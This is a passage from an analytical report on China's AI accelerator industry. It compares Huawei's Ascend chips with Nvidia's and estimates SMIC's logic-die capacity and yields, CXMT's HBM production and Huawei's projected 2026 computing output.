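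Huawei's 950DT costs half as much as Nvidia's B300, so the gap in arithmetic performance is half as large per dollar as per chip. The 950DT also has half the bandwidth, so the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar. For decode, the 950DT might be as good a purchase as the B300 if Huawei's software used its hardware as well as Nvidia's does, which Epoch AI doubts.

The tie also depends heavily on the assumed price. Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, blaming a component shortage, according to *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. If $20,000 was the price before the increase, the chip now costs about $32,000, and the B300 would deliver 5.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar and 1.6 times as much bandwidth per dollar. If $20,000 already includes the increase, Epoch AI's figures still hold.

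But few Chinese companies can choose between these two chips at these prices, because Nvidia cannot legally sell them the B300. The seller who asked about $900,000 for a server with eight H200s in October wanted more than $110,000 per chip. Even at $32,000, a 950DT provides almost twice as much FP8 arithmetic per dollar as an H200 at that price, and nearly three times as much bandwidth. The server's price includes other parts, so Huawei's real advantage is smaller. Still, the 950DT is probably the better buy in mainland China for companies that can get one and whose programs run on it.

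### Other Chinese designers

Huawei's Chinese rivals publish fewer figures. Epoch AI lists Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba among the companies increasing production, and expects them to compete with Huawei for Chinese-made memory.

Cambricon specialises in AI chips, which it sells under the name Siyuan. Alibaba and Baidu design accelerators partly for their own data centres. In September 2025 Chinese state television showed an Alibaba chip with 96 gigabytes of memory, as much as Nvidia's H20. Two months later Baidu announced the Kunlun M100, for running models, and the M300, due in 2027, for both training and running them. Hygon, which built its business on server processors derived from AMD's designs, also sells accelerators.

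MetaX began mass production of its C600 in May 2026. According to Ma, the company says the manufacturing process is entirely domestic. If that is true, it matters more for China's independence from foreign suppliers than for the chip's performance. The next series, the C700, is still being designed. Moore Threads has adapted its software to models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, which makes its chips easier to adopt but not faster.

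Specifications alone are a poor basis for judging these firms, because a company can design a fast chip and still have no reliable way to get it made. In 2022 Biren announced the BR100, whose 8-bit speed on paper was about the same as the H100's. Biren had designed the chip for TSMC's factories, and the US export controls of that October put its production there in doubt.

### Tests of delivered speed

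Independent measurements of Ascend chips are scarce. The best-known is for the 910C, which ran models at 60% of the H100's speed in research by DeepSeek, according to a report Lockwood cites. The 910C's specified 16-bit speed is about 79% of the H100's, and its memory bandwidth is nearly the same. The share of its specified speed that the 910C achieved was therefore about three-quarters of the share the H100 achieved. This fits Epoch AI's view that specifications understate the gap, though it is a single result for an older chip.

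Software can also change results like this a lot. Epoch AI cites tests by SemiAnalysis in which the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. This nearly fivefold difference is larger than most of the hardware gaps between the 950DT and the H200. Any single benchmark of an Ascend chip therefore partly reflects how much work engineers put into tuning the software.

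Chinese laboratories' choice of chips is indirect evidence of the gap. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, while leading Chinese developers still train largely on Nvidia's chips. This fits the 950DT's specifications fairly well, since the chip is nearly as good as an H200 at decode but much weaker at arithmetic. But officials have also been steering companies towards domestic chips for running models, so DeepSeek's plan does not prove that it would choose Huawei in a free market.

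Yicai Global's *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC* reports that, in the view of Huawei's Xu, one Ascend chip still lags behind Nvidia's and Huawei competes by connecting many of them.

### Counting in years

Analysts measure how many years a chip trails Nvidia by finding the first Nvidia chip with similar performance and comparing launch dates. Epoch AI compares Huawei's Ascend 950DT, from late 2026, with Nvidia's H100, from 2022, and finds a gap of four years. It also finds a gap of about four years between the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, and Nvidia's B200, from late 2024. It estimates that Huawei will stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

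The first of these comparisons is generous at FP8, where the 950DT reaches only half the H100's speed. At 16 bits its speed falls between those of the H100 and Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, so the lag in raw arithmetic is between four and six years. For a model with 4-bit weights, the lag is about four years, because the H100 has no FP4 circuits and gains no arithmetic speed from the shorter numbers, so the 950DT matches its speed.

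A chip's lag also depends on the measure used. The 960DT will match the H100's FP8 speed more than four years after the H100 came out. But its memory will be faster than that of the Blackwell chips Nvidia first shipped in late 2024, so on bandwidth it will be only about two years behind. At its new target of 14 quadrillion FP4 operations per second, the 970 would slightly beat the B300, a 2025 chip, cutting the lag to about three years. At FP8 it would still be slower than two H100s combined.

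The performance gap can grow even if the lag in years stays constant. Nvidia's FP4 speed rose 2.6 times between the B300 and Rubin, about a year apart, while Huawei plans to double its speed each year. At those rates, Huawei would take longer each year to reach Nvidia's current level. Nvidia probably won't sustain that pace, however. Epoch AI's middle estimate for Rubin Ultra, the 2028 version of Rubin, is 38 quadrillion FP4 operations per second, about 9% more than Rubin. The Ascend 980, planned for 2029, would still be slower than the original Rubin at FP4, though its memory would be much faster.

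Measuring the gap in years is also probably misleading, because it implies that Huawei will follow Nvidia's path a few years later. Nvidia got from the H100 to Rubin partly by moving to better TSMC manufacturing processes, which Huawei cannot use, so Huawei has to reach the same performance another way.

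## Making logic dies without the best lithography machines

SMIC makes the logic dies for Huawei's Ascend 950 on a process that analysts call N+3, the third generation of its 7 nm-class technology. It has no EUV machines, so it prints each of the finest layers in several DUV exposures. The method works, and Huawei already sells phones and accelerators with such chips. But each wafer costs more and probably yields fewer good dies than one from TSMC.

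### Printing finer lines than one exposure allows

A lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries part of the circuit, onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Other machines etch the pattern into the material underneath before the factory starts the next layer. The key measurement is the pitch, the distance from one line to the next. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports a pitch of 32.5 nanometres in the finest wiring of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, based on a teardown in the SemiAnalysis laboratory. The smallest pitch a DUV machine can print in one exposure is about 76 nanometres.

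SMIC closes the difference with multipatterning. Ahmad and Wagner worked out how it probably makes the fins, the thin upright ridges of silicon that form the transistors:

1. SMIC prints parallel lines with a pitch of 128 nanometres, which one exposure can do easily.
2. It coats the lines with a thin film, then etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of each line.
3. It removes the original lines. Each leaves two thin walls, so the pitch is now 64 nanometres.
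4. It coats the walls with another film and repeats the process, which brings the pitch to 32 nanometres.
5. It etches this pattern into the silicon below.

Engineers call this self-aligned quadruple patterning because the thickness of the film sets the spacing, rather than the alignment of four exposures. Stopping after the third step gives double patterning. The semiconductor blogger chentfred, in *Two-Dimensional Metal Routing with SAQP-Class Patterning*, puts the limit of the quadruple method at 19 nanometres, a quarter of the limit for a single exposure.

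The method produces only long, unbroken lines, though, so the factory has to cut them with further exposures to make a working circuit. For a layer with five signal lines in each row of transistors, chentfred, in *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, counts one mask for the lines and up to four more for the cuts. SMIC is clearly trying to keep the number of masks down, since one of its patent applications describes a way to avoid two further masks that such a layer might otherwise need.

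Double patterning can print pitches down to about 38 nanometres, half the 76-nanometre limit of a single exposure. In SMIC's N+3 process, the two wiring layers above the finest one have pitches of 38 and 40 nanometres, so double patterning can shrink them almost no further. Ahmad and Wagner expect SMIC's next process, N+4, to need quadruple patterning on at least one of these layers as well.

### What the extra steps cost

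Every extra round of printing and etching takes machine time, so the same DUV machines finish fewer wafers. Each round also adds a chance of a misplaced pattern or a defect, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning Advancements For EUV* explains. An older article from the same publication, *Multi-Patterning Problems Grow*, warned that a 5 nm process without EUV might need eightfold patterning, which engineers regarded as a nightmare. SMIC has so far avoided eightfold patterning, partly by redesigning its transistor layout to save space.

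The investment bank JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend processor, while TSMC takes about three for a similar process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* splits SMIC's eight months into six for the wafer and two for packaging and assembly, but TSMC's 90 to 100 days cover only the wafer. Packaging at TSMC adds 30 to 60 days, so the like-for-like comparison is eight months against four or five.

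Multipatterning may not explain all of that gap either. TSMC's first 7 nm process also used only DUV machines and was much faster than SMIC's. 3DTested suggests that SMIC may have too few of the better DUV machines, or slower and less automated factories.

A slow process doesn't necessarily reduce a factory's monthly wafer output, but the factory needs more wafers in progress to maintain it. Its engineers also learn more slowly, because they wait months to see whether a change has improved the yield. Chips from new capacity take a long time to reach customers. If JP Morgan is right, an Ascend chip that Huawei receives in December 2026 began as a wafer in about April.

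### Half the density of TSMC's process

Labels such as "7 nm" no longer match the size of any part of a chip, so analysts compare processes by how many transistors fit in a square millimetre. Ahmad and Wagner measured the first two densities below and projected those for N+4 and N+5. The figure for TSMC's N3P comes from Epoch AI.

| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Accelerators that use it |
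|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | 108 | – |
| SMIC N+3 | 113 | Ascend 950 and 960 |
| SMIC N+4 (projection) | 138 | probably Ascend 970 |
| SMIC N+5 (projection) | 164 | – |
| TSMC N3P | 224 | Nvidia Rubin |

SMIC's N+3 is slightly denser than TSMC's N6, even though only N6 uses EUV, so SMIC has done well with the machines it has. But N+3 is only half as dense as TSMC's N3P. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030, because TSMC will introduce denser processes too.

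The chip-analysis firm TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* found N+3 significantly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, although Chinese and foreign reports sometimes call it a 5 nm process. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* says SMIC intended its performance to be comparable to 5 nm technology. The finest wiring in N+3 is more closely spaced than that in Intel's newest laptop chips, but Ahmad and Wagner call this a cherry-picked measurement, since wiring on other layers limits the design just as much.

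Density is also a poor guide to electricity use, which matters a great deal in a data centre. In Ahmad and Wagner's comparison, the fastest core in the Kirin 9030 drew 4.5 watts, while a low-power Apple core did 20% more work on whole-number calculations using 1 watt. Huawei's core design and SMIC's process both contribute to the difference, but the comparison cannot show how much each does.

### Why die size decides the yield

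A factory's yield, the share of dies that work, depends heavily on how large the dies are. The simplest model assumes that defects land on the wafer at random and that a single one ruins a die:

yield = exp(−defect density × die area)

Epoch AI illustrates this with the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip, and assumes that 70% of these dies work. The formula then gives a density of about 0.0026 defects per mm², or one per 384 mm². At that density, a 400 mm² die, the size Huawei uses in the Ascend 950, has slightly more than one defect on average, and about 35% of such dies have none. For the 665 mm² die of the Ascend 910C, the yield is about 18%.

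Larger dies also waste more of the wafer at its round edge. A 300 mm wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 mm², of which 50 work, enough for 25 Ascend 950s with two dies each. It holds about 80 dies of 665 mm², of which 14 work, enough for 7 Ascend 910Cs, which also use two dies each. So a million 950s need about 40,000 wafers and a million 910Cs about 140,000, not counting packaging losses.

The 70% is an assumption, and the result is quite sensitive to it:

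| Yield of the phone die | Yield of a 400 mm² die | Ascend 950s per wafer | Wafers for a million 950s | Ascend 910Cs per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22% | 16 | 62,000 | 3 |
| 70% | 35% | 25 | 40,000 | 7 |
| 80% | 52% | 37 | 27,000 | 14 |

A phone-die yield of 70% may be a little pessimistic. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* reports that Morgan Stanley expected SMIC's yield on Ascend dies to reach 30% by the end of 2025. For a 665 mm² die, that implies a phone-die yield of about 78%. However, Wccftech got the figure from a social media post, and it concerns the older N+2 process. Patterning is harder on N+3, and if that raised the defect density to a third above the first estimate, the yield of a 950 die would fall from 35% to 25%.

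Huawei can sell some dies with defects in the slower versions of the 950, which helps SMIC but isn't included in the formula.

Huawei's move to smaller dies looks sensible. A single 800 mm² die would have as much silicon as the two dies in a 950. Only about 12% of such dies would work, so a wafer would yield 8 chips instead of 25. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes the same approach, small dies joined by advanced packaging, as a way for Chinese designers to get reasonable yields and large volumes. Each 950 does less arithmetic than a 910C, but a wafer of 950s supplies about 12 H100-equivalents, compared with about 6 for a wafer of 910Cs.

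This gain will be hard to repeat with the Ascend 960, which probably needs about twice as much silicon as the 950. Making a million 960s would take about 80,000 wafers if each chip used four 400 mm² dies, or about 250,000 if each used two 800 mm² dies. The four-die design is harder to package, however, because one bad connection can ruin four good dies.

### How many wafers SMIC can supply

SMIC does not publish its capacity for advanced chips. Nikkei Asia's sources say that it avoids describing any of its factories as "advanced", so outsiders have to estimate, and their estimates are far apart:

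| Source | What it counts | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | SMIC, 7 nm-class and denser | 45,000 at the end of 2025; 60,000 in 2026; 80,000 in 2027 |
| Nikkei Asia, early 2026 | all Chinese factories, advanced chips | under 20,000, with a goal of 100,000 in one to two years |
| Tom's Hardware, 2026 | 22 nm and denser | 30,000 to 50,000 in 2025; 50,000 to 60,000 or more in 2026 |

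Patel and colleagues call their figures conservative, but they are hard to reconcile with the other estimates. If China could process at most 50,000 wafers a month at 22 nm and below in 2025, SMIC alone probably did not have capacity for 45,000 7 nm wafers a month. Some of the gap may be between capacity and output, since a factory with new machines takes time to reach full output. SMIC's capacity is growing. TrendForce's *SMIC 1H25 Net Profit Rises 35.6%, 7nm Capacity Reportedly to Double* (2025) relayed a Taiwanese newspaper's report that 7 nm capacity would double in 2026.

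With 60,000 wafers a month, SMIC could make the dies for a million Ascend 950s in about three weeks. Yet Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call that capacity a more immediate problem for China than chip design. Both can be true, because Ascend chips share SMIC's lines with many other products. Here is a rough estimate of a year's demand from only two customers, using the yield formula with the 70% phone die:

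| Product | Chips in a year | Wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | 1.07 million | 43,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 60,000 |
| Cambricon accelerators | 500,000 | 41,000 |
| Huawei phone chips | 30 million | 93,000 |
| Total | | 237,000 |

The Ascend numbers are Epoch AI's estimates for 2026. The Cambricon number is the company's target, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, and the table assumes one 700 mm² die per chip. The figure of 30 million Huawei phones is a guess, because Epoch AI says only that they ship in the tens of millions. Some 910C dies came from TSMC, which lowers the total.

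If Nikkei Asia's figure is right, China could process fewer than 240,000 advanced wafers a year, and these two companies alone would use almost all of them. If Patel and colleagues' figure of 720,000 is right, the two would leave two-thirds for everyone else. Reports of a scramble for capacity therefore suggest the lower figure was closer to the truth, at least at the start of 2026.

Huawei suffers least from such a shortage. Two people told Nikkei Asia that central and local governments help decide how much capacity each designer gets. Huawei comes first, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Sugon and smaller firms such as Moore Threads and MetaX. So a small designer may fail to get wafers while Huawei has more logic dies than it can use, because Huawei lacks the high-bandwidth memory to go with them.

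According to 3DTested, JP Morgan forecast in 2025 that Chinese factories would make 800,000 to 850,000 large dies for Huawei in 2026, counted in units of 700 mm². By area, that is enough for 700,000 to 740,000 Ascend 950s, slightly fewer than the 750,000 that Huawei reportedly planned to ship of the 950PR alone. But the forecast was made before the 950 went on sale, and smaller dies yield better. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make several times as many dies, and argued that memory would limit Huawei's production instead.

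SMIC's company-wide results are a poor guide to its production of advanced logic dies. It used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*) and 97.3% in the third (CFi.CN, 2026, *中芯国际Q3超预期 AI配套芯片拉动成熟制程供不应求*). But much of the new demand was for controllers, specialised memory and power chips that AI servers also need, which SMIC makes mostly on older processes. The company expects the AI supply chain to stay tight through 2027 (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*). It has also been moving capacity to Chinese customers, who supplied 90.8% of its third-quarter revenue (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

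### The dies from TSMC

Before SMIC could make large dies in quantity, Huawei got them from TSMC. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers in 2024 through Sophgo, which it describes as a shell company. Patel and colleagues count 2.9 million dies, which works out to roughly $170 per die.

Making that many dies at SMIC would have taken about 200,000 wafers at an 18% yield. That is more than three months of SMIC's entire advanced capacity by Patel and colleagues' estimate for 2026, and at least ten months by Nikkei Asia's lower figure. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out within nine months, so Huawei has probably depended on SMIC for nearly all new accelerator dies since about the middle of 2026.

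TSMC may still be indirectly helping China make AI chips. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has used shell companies to order network switches and server processors from TSMC, some of them on its 5 nm process. Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi and Oppo can also order from TSMC legally. Each wafer that TSMC processes for a Chinese customer frees capacity at SMIC for another wafer of AI chips. The stricter foundry checks in the American rule of November 2026 may make it harder to order through shell companies.

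### Huawei's own factories and Hua Hong

Huawei is also trying to become a chip manufacturer. Patel and colleagues report that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Some of this equipment goes into factories that they believe Huawei owns and runs. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei helped create, takes some of the equipment apart to copy it.

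Patel and colleagues cited reports that these factories could together produce more than SMIC in 2026. There is little sign that they have, and for now SMIC makes the Ascend 950. Of the firms linked to Huawei, Nikkei Asia describes PengXinWei as a base for research and test production and says Dongguan Guangmao Technologies is aiming for chips below 10 nm. Tom's Hardware says two new factories could exceed the output of SMIC's comparable lines once they are fully running, but it gives no date and says their ownership is unclear.

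Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, could add capacity sooner. It used to make only older kinds of chip, but the government wants it to help with advanced ones. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong's group on the government's instructions, and Nikkei Asia reports that Huawei has given Hua Hong some technical support. A second foundry would make the supply less vulnerable to American sanctions on SMIC. Hua Hong would still have to learn multipatterning in its own factory, which took SMIC several years, but it can probably learn faster with SMIC's recipes.

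### Chinese tools and EUV

*Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* (Tom's Hardware) reports that SMIC developed N+3 with equipment it bought before 2022, along with some Chinese tools. SMIC later stockpiled foreign machines as well. Patel and colleagues found that Japan and the Netherlands often copied new American restrictions about six months late or not at all, and that Chinese companies used the delay to order years' worth of equipment. They add that China could still import ASML's NXT:1980, an older DUV machine good enough for 7 nm-class chips.

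Chinese toolmakers are making progress, helped by Beijing's quotas for domestic equipment. American Affairs, a US policy journal, predicts that by 2028 every new Chinese factory will probably be able to run with half of its tools made in China, and attributes much of the progress to American export controls. Before the controls, Chinese chipmakers had little reason to risk their yields on unproven domestic machines.

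However, a factory that lacks one essential type of machine cannot make chips, so having half of the tools does not put China halfway to independence. The missing type is mostly lithography. Mark Li, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told Nikkei Asia that Chinese equipment makers had made meaningful progress except in lithography, particularly EUV. Epoch AI expects that China's own advanced lithography machines probably won't arrive until after 2030.

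Chinese toolmakers can help SMIC make denser chips with DUV lithography. SiCarrier has patented a variant of quadruple patterning and claims that its equipment could help China reach 5 nm. chentfred, in *SiCarrier's SAQP-Class Patterning Technique*, calls the claim promotional, though the patent does describe a method that uses only DUV. Ahmad and Wagner project that SMIC's N+4 process would roughly match the density of TSMC's N5, which is consistent with SiCarrier's claim. They expect N+4 to take longer than N+3 did, cost more and leave less room for error. Yu (2026), in *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does*, is more optimistic about what China can make without catching up in lithography.

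Software is a smaller obstacle. Huawei has no access to the leading American chip-design programs, but it has designed several phone processors for N+2 and N+3 with Chinese tools. Ahmad and Wagner found only one type of basic transistor layout in the Kirin 9030, whereas TSMC's customers can mix a compact type with a faster one. They think the limited Chinese software is part of the reason.

### LogicFolding: stacking one logic die on another

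If SMIC cannot fit many more transistors on each square millimetre, Huawei can try to put a second layer of them on top, an approach it calls LogicFolding. It splits a block of circuitry between two dies and bonds them face to face, so that signals can travel a short distance up or down instead of along a longer wire across the chip. Shorter wires save power and allow a faster clock.

The bond has to carry a very large number of signals. Memory makers usually join stacked dies with tiny balls of solder, but these are too large and too far apart to connect two halves of the same circuit. Huawei needs hybrid bonding, which presses the copper pads on one die directly against those on the other. YMTC, a Chinese memory maker, already uses hybrid bonding for flash memory, which tolerates defects better and gives off less heat than logic.

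Huawei is folding phone chips first. It reports that its folded 2026 Kirin chip has 54% more transistors per unit of area, 41% lower power use and a 13% higher peak clock speed. Fully stacking two layers would have doubled the density, so the 54% gain fits Epoch AI's description of the chip as only partly folded. Huawei plans several more generations of folded phone chips before it uses the technique in an accelerator, the Ascend 990, in 2030.

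Yield is a good reason to wait. If a factory bonds two whole wafers and then cuts them up, both dies in a stack have to work. If 70% of phone dies work, about half the stacks will (0.7 × 0.7). With 400 mm² dies, about one stack in eight works, and with 800 mm² dies, fewer than one in fifty. Bonding could also ruin some of the good ones. Huawei could instead test the dies first and bond only those that work. Suitable machines exist, but it is hard to test half of a circuit when the other half is on a different die.

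Heat is the other big problem. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts, while an accelerator draws hundreds, and the lower die in a stack must release its heat through or around the upper one. Supplying power to both layers also becomes harder as the dies grow.

Huawei can buy most of the machines for a two-layer chip. Epoch AI finds that American export controls do not cover the main bonding tools, but they do cover some tools Huawei would need for three or more layers and for better yields. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of hybrid bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter, which suggests strong Chinese interest. Besi does not say which customers bought the machines or what those customers make.

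Huawei says stacking will give its chips the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. That density is the number of transistors in all the layers divided by the area of one, so it is not comparable with the usual figures for TSMC's processes, which count a single layer. Ahmad and Wagner used the same method for AMD's MI450X, an accelerator with stacked dies, and got 460 million transistors per mm² in 2026. Huawei's plan comes to 295 million in 2031.

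Nvidia also plans to stack logic in its Feynman generation, due in 2028. Two layers of TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process would give Feynman more than 500 million transistors per mm². The Ascend 970, due late that year without stacking, would have about 137 million. LogicFolding could narrow this gap after 2030, but it will add little to Huawei's total output before then, because even if the Ascend 990 arrives on time, it will have been on sale for at most a year by the end of 2030.

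## Memory supply and China's total output of AI computing power

Huawei will make about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, according to Epoch AI, but only about 240,000 of them will contain Chinese-made HBM. The rest will use foreign HBM or a slower kind of memory. Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's output, so any estimate of that output has to start with its sources of memory.

### How HBM is made

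HBM is a stack of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. Making it takes five main steps:

1. A memory maker produces DRAM dies on a wafer. Dies for HBM are larger than ordinary ones and have to perform better.
2. It etches narrow holes down through the silicon and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias carry signals and power between the layers.
3. It glues the wafer to a carrier and grinds it down to a few tens of micrometres, thinner than most human hairs.
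4. It cuts out the dies, stacks 8 or 12 good ones and joins them with tiny balls of solder.
5. A packaging company sets the finished stack beside a logic die on the interposer.

Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that 35% of CXMT's dies work when it makes DRAM for HBM3, the generation Nvidia used in the H100. A mature factory making ordinary memory of the same generation gets 85% to 90%. They expect 70% of CXMT's working dies to survive stacking and packaging, which leaves about 25% usable. By these estimates CXMT loses far more dies in making the DRAM than in stacking it, although the paper calls stacking the major obstacle. Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* also describes making the DRAM as the harder job.

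Taller stacks are harder to make because the thin dies crack, warp and trap heat. If 70% of eight-layer stacks survive and each layer carries the same risk, about 59% of twelve-layer stacks would survive.

CXMT also has little financial incentive to make HBM at the moment. A wafer of ordinary DRAM supplies more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and a worldwide shortage has made ordinary DRAM very profitable. CXMT's operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter of 2026, almost entirely on ordinary memory. It listed no HBM project among the uses of the 29.5 billion yuan (about $4 billion) that it planned to raise by selling shares. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to move capacity to HBM anyway, because the government wants the memory for AI chips.

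### How far CXMT and XMC have got

CXMT is now the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, and in September 2026 it announced mass production of its fifth generation of DRAM, according to Ma. Its HBM has progressed more slowly. In January Tom's Hardware reported that CXMT planned to mass-produce HBM3 during 2026. Later Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* relayed a Korean report that the memory was still in testing and would probably miss that target. In June Wang and colleagues thought CXMT might skip HBM3 for HBM3E, a faster version. By September it was making small quantities of HBM3E, which Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head were testing, according to The Investor, a South Korean news site.

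Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported in late October that CXMT expected to begin limited production of HBM3E by the end of December. Only 20% to 30% of its output was usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. In tests the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E, and one source expected it to cost more than foreign equivalents. Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet.

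The Wuhan chipmaker XMC, a much smaller supplier, was developing HBM with Huawei by 2024, according to the South China Morning Post. YMTC, a flash-memory company with ties to XMC, is developing its own through-silicon vias, TrendForce reports. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and that all of it goes to Huawei.

Wang and colleagues estimate how CXMT will divide its capacity:

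| End of year | All DRAM (wafers per month) | HBM (wafers per month) | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

These wafer counts overstate CXMT's position against its rivals because its yields are low. At a 25% yield, 30,000 wafers supply about as much usable HBM as 11,000 would at SK Hynix's 70%.

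### Foreign stock, smuggled HBM and slower memory

Chinese companies filled the gap mainly by stockpiling foreign memory. They held about 13 million foreign stacks when the American controls took effect at the end of 2024. Patel and colleagues count 11.4 million from Samsung alone. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* values the 7 million stacks that Samsung shipped in the last month before the controls at more than $1 billion, or roughly $150 each.

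Epoch AI estimates how much of this stock Huawei had left for 2026. At 16 gigabytes a stack, 13 million stacks hold 208 million gigabytes, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of that, or 166 million. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128. Those chips contain 97 million gigabytes, but if one package in five fails, Huawei used about 122 million to make them. The remaining memory, about 45 million gigabytes, would be enough for another 280,000 910Cs at the same failure rate.

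Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI looked at two Asian distributors whose revenue jumped, assumed the excess came from selling restricted HBM, and converted it to gigabytes at $15 each. By this estimate, the HBM smuggled in 2025 left enough of the stockpile unused to make another 150,000 910Cs, and the HBM smuggled in 2026 is enough for 80,000 950DTs. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative. It may also be too high, since Reuters' sources said HBM bought unofficially can cost several times the normal price. If Huawei paid $30 a gigabyte, the same revenue would represent half as much HBM. Wang and colleagues believe some Chinese companies were still getting foreign HBM3 in mid-2026.

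Huawei also designed a chip, the 950PR, that probably needs no HBM. Huawei describes the chip's memory as its own design, and Epoch AI thinks the memory is closer to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM found in phones. The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C but reads it half as fast. In a picture that is supposed to show the chip, the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Huawei also started making the 950PR when CXMT had plenty of LPDDR to sell but very little HBM. Patel and colleagues had dismissed this kind of memory as unsuitable for the leading language models, but Huawei reduced the problem by aiming the 950PR at prefill.

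### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Adding up the memory sources gives the total. The H100-equivalents below follow Epoch AI's method:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | not HBM, probably CXMT | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| 910C | foreign stockpile, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 0.505 | 121,000 |
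| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.505 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 0.59 (average) | 880,000 |

Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips, 3.9 times as many as Huawei, with a total computing power of 23 million H100-equivalents. Its average chip supplies 3.9 H100-equivalents, 6.6 times as much as Huawei's 0.59. Together, these differences give Nvidia about 26 times Huawei's total computing power, which Epoch AI rounds to 25. Even at the end of the uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei, it would make only 6% as much computing power as Nvidia.

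Chips with foreign memory make up a third of Huawei's units but 43% of its computing power. Most of that 43% comes from 910Cs, and the stock of foreign memory they use should run out during 2026. Chips with Chinese HBM provide only 14% of the computing power.

Counting units also exaggerates Huawei's growth. The number of chips will rise 88% from about 800,000 in 2025, but many of the new chips have less computing power than the 910C. If the 910B, which has one logic die instead of two, is half as fast as the 910C, then the 653,000 910Cs and 152,000 910Bs that Patel and colleagues give for 2025 equal about 576,000 H100s. Computing power would then grow by only about 53%.

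Two rows in the table look doubtful. The figure of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM is hard to reconcile with reports from October and November that CXMT was only about to begin limited production. Someone is making HBM for Huawei, but The Straits Times notes that Huawei has given few details about how it produces its memory.

The 750,000 950PRs are Huawei's target. Insiders quoted by RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, expected mass production to begin in April and full shipments in the second half of the year. SMIC takes about eight months to turn wafers into finished chips, so wafers started in April would be ready only in December. Unless SMIC started most of the wafers earlier, Huawei will miss the target.

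| Assumption | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate | 1,500,000 | 880,000 | 3.8% |
| No Chinese HBM in 2026 | 1,260,000 | 760,000 | 3.3% |
| Half the planned 950PRs | 1,125,000 | 690,000 | 3.0% |
| Both | 885,000 | 570,000 | 2.5% |

So the unit count could be off by 40% without changing the comparison with Nvidia much.

### Cambricon and the other designers

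Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese-designed AI computing power. If that is right, Chinese designers will make a total of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, just under 5% of Nvidia's output. The 600,000 H200s that Beijing was keeping in Hong Kong would provide more than half as much computing power as those Chinese chips.

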